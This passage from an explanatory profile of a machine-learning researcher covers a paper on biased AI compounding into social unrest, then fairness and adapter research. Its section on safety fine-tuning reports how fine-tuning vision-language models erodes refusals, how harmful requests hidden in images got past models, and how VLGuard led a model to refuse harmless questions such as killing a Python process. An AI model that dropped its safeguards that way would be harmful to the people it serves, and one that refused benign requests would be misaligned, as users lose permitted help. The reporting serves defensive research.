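So bias can compound, but r depends on how people use the model's outputs and what else they put in the training data.

### From bias to unrest

Harms in different areas plausibly reinforce one another. Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased model has less income, which may lead to a worse credit score and poorer health. If other models then use each of these as an input, a single mistake can affect many later decisions about that person.

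However, whether AI makes society less fair also depends on the decisions it replaces. At traditional US mortgage lenders, Latino and Black borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest than otherwise similar borrowers. At financial technology companies, which rely more on algorithms, the difference was 0.053 points, so the algorithms still discriminated, but by about a third less. A possible reply is that a popular model can reject the same people at every lender that uses it, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only one branch.

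Bohdal and the co-authors worry about giving AI too many critical functions, and they cite reports on labour shortages and on the money AI could save governments. The shortages and the savings are both reasons for institutions to keep using a biased system, especially if the staff who once did the work have left.

Some systems have been withdrawn, though. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that penalized applications containing the word "women's". In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust school grades, which hurt disadvantaged students. A Harvard Business Review article describes the outcry as immediate, and the government dropped the adjusted grades within days. But the students all learned their grades at once and could compare them with their teachers' predictions, whereas a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know what a fairer system would have decided.

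In the 2023 paper, unfair AI is a social stressor, a condition that raises tension in a society and can contribute to unrest. When AI is biased, people's grievances depend on the unfairness they perceive, which may be far less or far more than a researcher would measure.

Bohdal and the co-authors use Syria as one example of stressors leading to violence. They cite 2015 work by Kelley and colleagues that linked climate change to the severe drought before the civil war, and the drought to migration into the cities. Other researchers have disputed how much climate change contributed to the drought, how many people moved because of it and whether this migration helped to start the war. If a major drought's role in a past war is so hard to establish, nobody can be confident about the role of biased software in a future one.

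The final step, from unrest to danger for civilization, has the least support. Unrest can be terrible for a country without threatening the world, and it sometimes ends an injustice. The paper itself cites a history of India's struggle for independence. To cause a global collapse, unrest would have to spread to many countries at about the same time and disable institutions that people can't quickly rebuild.

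A long chain of possible steps can also seem more likely than it is. To illustrate, if each of the seven steps had an 80% chance of following from those before it, the whole chain would have a 21% chance of happening. At 50% each, the chance would be under 1%.

Bohdal and the co-authors could reply that even a small chance of a disaster on this scale deserves attention, and that fairer AI would be worth having even without that risk. They never present collapse as the expected outcome. They conclude that researchers and institutions are interested enough in fairness that the severe risks "can be avoided", if they take care and do much more research. A milder version of the abstract mentions only "undesirable long-term implications", not unrest or collapse.

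### Fairness and existential risk

*Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, from the University of Cambridge, describes how research on the risks of AI has tended to form two clusters. One studies systems that exist or soon will, and the other studies existential risks from human-level AI. Bohdal's 2023 paper starts with unfair AI, a typical subject of the first cluster, and argues that it could destabilize society, an outcome that usually concerns the second. Its authors call this approach "relatively unique" in the existential-risk literature. They also take seriously the danger from highly intelligent AI whose goals conflict with human values, writing, "We believe both present risks and deserve significant attention."

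This kind of argument suited the conference. In *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, Zimmer, Undheim and Edwards (2023) summarize the proceedings and highlight how "merely" catastrophic risks could combine to threaten human survival.

Fairness and AI safety also have a more formal connection. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report on a meeting at Stanford in November 2023 between safety researchers and researchers on fairness and ethics. Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented a result from work with Simon Zhuang about a system that optimizes only some of the things people care about. Under certain assumptions, the system eventually makes the neglected things arbitrarily bad by trading them for gains elsewhere. If the neglected things are the interests of one group, that group ends up worse off than before. Some in the audience doubted that the assumptions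 hold for real systems. Still, the result shows how serious harm could arise without ever-growing bias in the training data.

Since 2023, other researchers have developed the idea that existential risk can accumulate through many smaller harms rather than come from a single decisive catastrophe. In one version, called gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people in the economy and government until they have little influence left. The mechanism in the 2023 paper is almost the opposite, because people still have enough power to bring institutions down.

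It is also hard to see from these later accounts how one step leads to the next. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps risks as detailed causal pathways, so that people can assess and interrupt them at each stage. The 2023 argument would benefit from similar mapping, particularly of the steps after bias turns into grievance.

### What came of the recommendations

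The paper ends with three proposals. One is a "science of iterative bias amplification", which would study how today's AI decisions affect the fairness of later systems. Bohdal and the co-authors suggest agent-based modelling, which simulates many individuals and their interactions.

Parts of this science already existed, such as Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, which simulates an AI system making a series of decisions that change its environment. Research has grown considerably since 2023. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) built a framework to track how one model's mistakes and unfairness become part of the supposed ground truth for later models. *FairSense* (2025) examines the long-term fairness of machine-learning systems. The retraining experiment with biographies is close to the research the paper recommended. Simulations and small experiments still greatly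 outnumber studies that follow a real institution through several generations of AI.

The paper also proposes creating large synthetic datasets that represent fair outcomes. Developers would first train models on these datasets, then fine-tune the models on a smaller amount of carefully chosen real data. Governments and other large institutions would fund the work after consulting the people affected. No project on that scale seems to have followed.

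Later research has cast more doubt on this proposal than on the others. Experiments by Wyllie and colleagues and by Proskurina and colleagues suggest that synthetic data can make bias worse. These experiments don't refute the proposal, because they used data that models generated from what they had already learned, whereas the proposal is for data that people design to be fair. But whoever designs such data must still choose between conflicting definitions of fairness, and a model trained on balanced data can still be unfair.

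Regulation has made more progress. Bohdal and co-authors called for transparency, human involvement in important decisions and monitoring of systems after deployment. The EU's AI Act provides for monitoring high-risk systems once they are in use. Its largest fines, for prohibited practices, reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to IBM's *What is algorithmic bias?*. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of AI hiring tools, according to Dalhousie University's *Responsible AI for Business Leaders*.

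Even a yearly audit tests a system at only one point in time, and Laufer's simulation shows how a one-off test can miss a bias that grows later. Researchers are working on continuous checks. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) treat fairness as something to monitor and enforce while a system runs, using a simple mathematical model based on sequences of coin tosses whose bias may change. *DriftFair*, by Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues (2026), addresses distribution shift by detecting harmful changes in the data, locating where fairness is at risk and adding training examples there.

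The 2023 paper has attracted little discussion, and none of this progress can confidently be credited to it. The closest thing to a published response is a short summary by Trond Undheim, one of the conference organizers, in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*. Undheim describes the feedback loop as new models being trained on biased models, but leaves out the other half of the loop, the effects on people's lives. Proskurina and colleagues don't cite the 2023 paper, although their experiment tests one of its central claims.

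Bohdal does not appear to have stated views on AI risk elsewhere. The later papers on fairness and safety deal with narrower technical problems.

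## Adapting pretrained models for fairness, safety and use on phones

Since 2023, Bohdal has mostly worked on ways to change what a large pretrained model does efficiently and without side effects. Avoiding side effects is the hard part, because fine-tuning a model on a hospital's images may produce one that diagnoses men better than women, or one that can reproduce a patient's X-ray. Similarly, a chatbot trained to understand pictures may start answering dangerous questions it used to refuse.

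Bohdal is the second author of most of these papers. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on research, so Raman Dutt, Yongshuo Zong, Donald Shenaj and Taha Ceritli deserve much of the credit.

### Adapters and LoRA

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, the weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are all that it trains:

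W + ΔW = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. Suppose W is 1,000 by 1,000. Full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA with r = 4 trains 4,000 in B and 4,000 in A, or 0.8% as many. The small rank limits the changes LoRA can make, because each column of BA is a weighted sum of the same four columns of B. Hu and colleagues guessed that a new task rarely needs a more complicated change. In their tests on four families of language models, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

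B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, a developer can add BA to W once and run the model at its normal speed, then subtract BA to switch tasks. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, a fully fine-tuned copy takes 350 GB, while an adapter can take 35 MB. Storing the original model with a hundred such adapters therefore takes about 354 GB, instead of 35 TB for a hundred fully fine-tuned copies.

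Another way to limit the change is to fine-tune only some of the model's existing parameters and freeze the rest. Bohdal's last Edinburgh papers with Dutt use a search to choose which parameters to fine-tune.

### FairTune

Large networks can fit their training examples almost perfectly, which makes them almost perfectly accurate for every group of patients in the training data. A rule requiring equal performance on those data then has nothing left to correct, and the unfairness appears on new patients. Calibration has the same problem. *FairTune* (Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) uses the same approach as Bohdal's calibration work, moving the fairness goal to the outer optimization problem, where it is measured on validation data. The paper appeared at ICLR 2024, and Bohdal is second of four authors.

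The starting point is an image model that has learned from everyday photographs. It has 12 layers with three kinds of component each, which makes 36 components to freeze or fine-tune and about 69 billion possible combinations. FairTune searches them as follows:

1. Propose a combination, called a mask, and a learning rate.
2. Fine-tune the chosen components on the training images in the ordinary way.
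3. Measure how well the model does on validation images from the group it serves worst.
4. Use the result to propose a better mask, and stop unpromising runs early.

In the notation of the doctoral work, with the mask as the hyperparameter ω, the search looks for

ω* = argmin_ω max_s L_val,s(θ*(ω))

where L_val,s is the validation loss for group s. The max picks out the worst-off group. Performance here means AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect model 100%.

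The seven datasets cover skin photographs (Fitzpatrick17K and HAM10000), eye images (Papila and Harvard-GF3300), chest X-rays (CheXpert), brain scans (OASIS-1) and abdominal scans (OL3I). The researchers divided the patients by age, sex, skin type or race, one attribute at a time, which gave 14 comparisons. These are the averages on test images, with AUROC in per cent:

| Method | All patients | Worst-off group | Gap between groups |
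|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 79.9 | 76.7 | 4.6 |
| Attention layers only | 81.5 | 77.9 | 5.7 |
| FairPrune (designed for fairness) | 72.9 | 69.1 | 5.4 |
| FSCL (designed for fairness) | 74.2 | 70.3 | 6.1 |
| FairTune | 85.7 | 83.1 | 3.6 |

Full fine-tuning is a strong baseline. An earlier benchmark led by Zong found that none of the fairness methods it tested was significantly better than well-tuned ordinary training.

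FairTune improved the result for the worst-off group in all 14 comparisons with full fine-tuning, but the gap between groups widened in four of them. On the Papila eye images, the result for the worse-off sex rose from 88.8% to 90.2%, but the gap grew from 0.2 to 3.6 points because the other sex gained more. Dutt and colleagues deliberately focused on the worst-off group, because a method that only tries to close the gap can succeed by making the model worse for everyone else without helping any patient.

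On five of the datasets, most of the worst-off group's gain came without aiming at fairness. When the researchers ran the same search with overall performance as the goal, that group still rose from 75.1% to 80.4%, and the fairness goal added only another 1.8 points. But the gap between groups grew from 3.7 points with full fine-tuning to 5.0 when the search aimed at overall performance, compared with 3.4 when it aimed at the worst-off group. So choosing the right parameters helps every group, but the search has to take group differences into account to keep the benefits from going mostly to those already ahead.

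On Fitzpatrick17K, the search took 48 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), compared with 14 for carefully tuned full fine-tuning. The paper suggests PASHA as one way to shorten the search. FairTune also requires a group label for each validation patient, which hospitals don't always record. Each test set came from the same collection as its training images, so the results can't show whether a model would stay fair at another hospital, one of the main concerns in the 2023 paper on society.

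### MemControl

Hospitals can't freely share patients' scans. They could share artificial scans from an image generator instead, but generators sometimes memorize training images and produce near-copies, which could let someone identify a patient. *MemControl* (Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) applies the FairTune search to this problem, with new goals. Bohdal is second of five authors on the paper, which appeared at WACV 2025.

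The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about 110,000 chest X-rays and their radiology reports. The outer search had two goals, good images and little memorization. These goals conflict because a model that isn't trained on X-rays avoids memorizing them but can't generate them. To make memorization easy to detect during the search, the researchers planted 100 images in the training data, each repeated 50 times. They then looked for masks that no other mask beat on both goals, and picked one that balanced the two well.

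A standard test extracted 356 memorized images from the fully fine-tuned model and 28 from the model fine-tuned with MemControl, which also generated more realistic images. With the chosen mask, training updated only 0.019% of the parameters in the image-generating network.

SV-DIFF, an existing method that trains few parameters, achieved much of that improvement without a search, reducing the number to 63 with images of nearly the same quality. Combining MemControl with an earlier safeguard reduced it further, to 16. Even 16 is too many if the images are of real patients, and a better extraction method might find more.

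The mask also worked on a different collection, of everyday objects, where the number of extracted images fell from 226 to 108. The original model gave 105 without any fine-tuning, so almost none of the remaining memorization came from the new training. Because the mask worked on both collections, a hospital may be able to reuse one that someone else has found instead of searching for its own.

### Safety lost and restored

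Developers often build a vision-language model by connecting a language model that already refuses harmful requests to an image-processing network, then fine-tuning the combination on questions about pictures. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues showed in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (ICML 2024) that this fine-tuning can undo part of the safety training, even for questions with no picture. Bohdal is the second of five authors.

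One cause was harmful examples in the training data. An automatic filter flagged 247 of them in the data for LLaVA, a popular open model. Removing them and retraining helped, but didn't restore the original level of safety. On the uncleaned data, LoRA was riskier than full fine-tuning, although it trains far fewer parameters. The difference mostly disappeared after the cleaning. The researchers suspect that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, including bad ones.

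As a remedy, the team built VLGuard, a set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 instructions and suitable responses. About half of the images are harmful in themselves. The others come with both a harmless and a harmful instruction, so that the model has to learn to tell the two apart. The researchers then fine-tuned the finished models on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples, which took less than an hour on two graphics processors for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. The table gives the share of requests that this model answered:

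| Request | Language model alone | LLaVA | LLaVA after VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe question, text only | 9.5% | 26.5% | 6.0% |
| Harmless question that sounds unsafe, text only | 74.0% | 91.2% | 80.8% |
| Unsafe instruction about a safe image | – | 87.5% | 0.9% |
| Unsafe image | – | 72.6% | 0.2% |

The "almost" in the title is fair. Scores on general tests of usefulness barely changed, but the model became more likely to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Without the 5,000 ordinary examples, it answered only 41.6% of these questions.

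The near-zero rates in the last two rows somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers made the test and training images in the same way. But on a separate test that hides harmful requests in images, the model's failure rate also fell from 90.4% to zero, while safety training on text alone left it at 87%. In another experiment, the model still refused unsafe privacy-related images after the researchers left all privacy-related examples out of the training data.

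Attackers with access to a model's internals could still make it more harmful, though it stayed safer than the original. Zong and colleagues don't claim that the models are secure. The experiments used open models from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's products. The warning about fine-tuning is more likely to still apply, because people continue to download finished models and train them further.

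### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning adapts a model through examples in the prompt, without any training. *VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024) measures how well this works when the examples contain images. Bohdal is a joint first author, listed second of three.

Researchers had mostly tested how models learn from examples by using image captions and questions about pictures, and more examples seemed to help a little. Zong and colleagues found that the models were mainly learning to phrase answers the way the tests required. When they used another language model to score the answers by meaning, the benefit almost vanished.

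They therefore designed tasks that a model can't solve without learning from the examples. In one, the examples give invented names such as "dax" to kinds of object, and the model has to name the object in a new picture. In another, the model is given sums like "1 ? 3 = 4" and has to infer that the question mark means addition, then solve a new sum. Four of the ten tasks require the model to generate an image.

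The results were uneven. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model with 72 billion parameters, scored 98.7% on the invented names. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 92% on the sums, but 74% when the two numbers were in separate images. On deciding whether two pictures show the same kind of object, it scored 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Several models did worse when given more examples, apparently because each image takes up so much of the prompt. Replacing the images with written descriptions helped a lot. Giving two of the models room for longer prompts often didn't help, so lack of space was only part of the problem.

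GPT-4V and LLaVA-OneVision are several generations old by late 2026, and newer large models have probably overtaken their scores. Size clearly mattered even then. In one comparison, the 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision improved with more examples on every task, while the versions with 7 billion and half a billion parameters often failed. A phone can't run a model that large, and small models also have little room for examples in the prompt, which is one reason Bohdal's work at Samsung went back to adapters.

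### Why phones need merged adapters

Running a model on the phone keeps private messages off a company's servers. The models that fit typically have one to three billion parameters and don't follow instructions well enough without adapters. In Samsung's experiments with a one-billion-parameter model, each adapter took up 45 MB. Five functions in eight languages would need 40 adapters, or 1.8 GB. Merging combines several adapters into fewer, but the combined version usually does each job worse.

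*HydraOpt* (Ceritli, Bohdal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the damage. LoRA adapters trained for different tasks have similar A matrices but different B matrices, so HydraOpt looks for one shared A matrix and a smaller set of B matrices that together reproduce the original adapters as closely as possible. It needs only the adapters, not examples of the tasks. Bohdal is second of seven authors, and the paper appeared at EMNLP 2025.

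These are the average scores, out of 100, for a one-billion-parameter model on five English tasks, including summarizing and correcting grammar:

| Method | Storage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0% | 17.0 |
| Five separate adapters | 100% | 43.2 |
| Simple merging into one | 20% | 30.0 |
| HydraOpt, one B | 20% | 29.1 |
| HydraOpt, two Bs | 28% | 31.5 |
| HydraOpt, five Bs | 52% | 41.8 |

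The main result, in the last row, is a 48% cut in storage, which lowered performance by 0.2 to 1.8 points across four models. At the smallest storage size, HydraOpt is no better than simple merging, so it offers a good compromise at about half the storage but not much below that. In the best setting, it also keeps one B matrix per task, so storage still grows with every new task.

*K-Merge* (Shenaj, Bohdal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a phone has room for a fixed number of adapters, but new ones arrive one at a time as the user asks for another language or function. When a new adapter arrives, the method chooses which ones to merge while trying to preserve the tasks already supported. Like HydraOpt, it needs no task data. The paper appeared at ACL 2026, with Bohdal as second of six authors. Bohdal is also first author of the 2026 paper on clustering adapters before merging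 them.

### Two jobs at once

A merged adapter can summarize or translate, but some users need both at once. For example, someone who has just moved to Spain may want a long group chat summarized in their own language. Bohdal (first author), Ozay and four colleagues called this compositional multi-tasking in *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models* (2025). If T₁ is summarizing and T₂ is translating, the phone should compute T₂(T₁(x)) for a conversation x in a single run of the model.

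Bohdal's method, Learnable Calibration, adds a very small set of parameters to the merged adapters to correct the mixture. A server trains these parameters in advance, using examples of the combined task. The two more obvious solutions don't suit a phone, because running the model twice is slow and training a special adapter for every combination takes up the storage that merging was meant to save.

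A companion paper, Bohdal, Theodosiadis and colleagues (2025), in *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models*, turned the idea into an Android app that ran entirely on a Samsung S23 Ultra. Bohdal is first of 13 authors. The app used a variant called projection merge, which averages the two adapters and multiplies the result by two small trained matrices:

ΔW = P₂P₁(½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂)

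The researchers compared the methods on a server, using English conversations and Spanish summaries. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording appears in the same order in a reference summary.

| Method | Runs of the model | Extra storage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple merging | 1 | none | 20.3 |
| Summarize, then translate | 2 | none | 29.3 |
| Special adapter | 1 | 45.1 MB | 27.0 |
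| Learnable Calibration | 1 | 0.05 MB | 26.5 |
| Projection merge | 1 | 0.2 MB | 30.2 |
| Learnable Calibration++ (larger version) | 1 | 0.35 MB | 32.6 |

The savings are impressive, but some of the small corrections' advantage in the scores may come from imitating a machine translator's wording. The references were machine translations of English summaries, and the corrections learned from references made the same way. The need for such corrections may also decrease over time, since Bohdal and colleagues note that larger models can already follow a combined instruction acceptably without them.

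### Merging pictures and styles

Image generators have adapters too. One might teach the generator what a particular dog looks like, and another how to imitate a watercolour. In *LoRA.rar*, Shenaj, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) aimed to combine such a pair quickly enough for use on a phone. Bohdal is the second of five authors, and the paper appeared at ICCV 2025.

Simple averaging often loses the dog or the style. An earlier method, ZipLoRA, gives every column of each adapter's update its own weight, but it must learn the weights afresh for each pair, which takes minutes. LoRA.rar instead trains a small hypernetwork on many pairs in advance, which is effectively meta-learning. The hypernetwork takes the matching columns of two new adapters and predicts their weights directly, making the merge more than 4,000 times faster.

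Shenaj and colleagues also found that a picture could score well on the usual automatic measures even if it copied the style image or showed none of its style. They instead used a vision-language model to check the subject and the style separately, and counted a picture as correct only if it passed both checks. LoRA.rar beat the earlier methods on this measure and according to human evaluators.

Other researchers have already adopted the column-by-column approach. *DA-MergeLoRA* (2026) uses it to address distribution shift, combining adapters from several kinds of images when a model is given a new kind.

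Bohdal is also the second author of two 2025 papers on other ways to improve small on-device models. MemLoRA trains adapters for memory systems, which let an assistant use information from earlier conversations. CG-TTRL applies reinforcement learning while the model is in use.

### Fairness in the Samsung work

The Samsung experiments described here measure output quality, speed, memory and storage. The main measures in HydraOpt, LoRA.rar and the two papers on compositional multi-tasking don't compare how well the system works for different groups of people, and K-Merge's stated goals concern task performance and limited resources.

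The omission matters because an average can hide worse results for one group, as FairTune showed. Merging adapters could reduce quality more for some users' tone or dialect than for others', and a ROUGE score averaged over all users wouldn't reveal it. HydraOpt's tests in eight languages come closest to checking for this, since a phone that summarizes well in English but badly in Korean serves its users unequally. Ceritli and colleagues report similar improvements across the languages, but they present this as evidence that the method works widely and don't discuss fairness.
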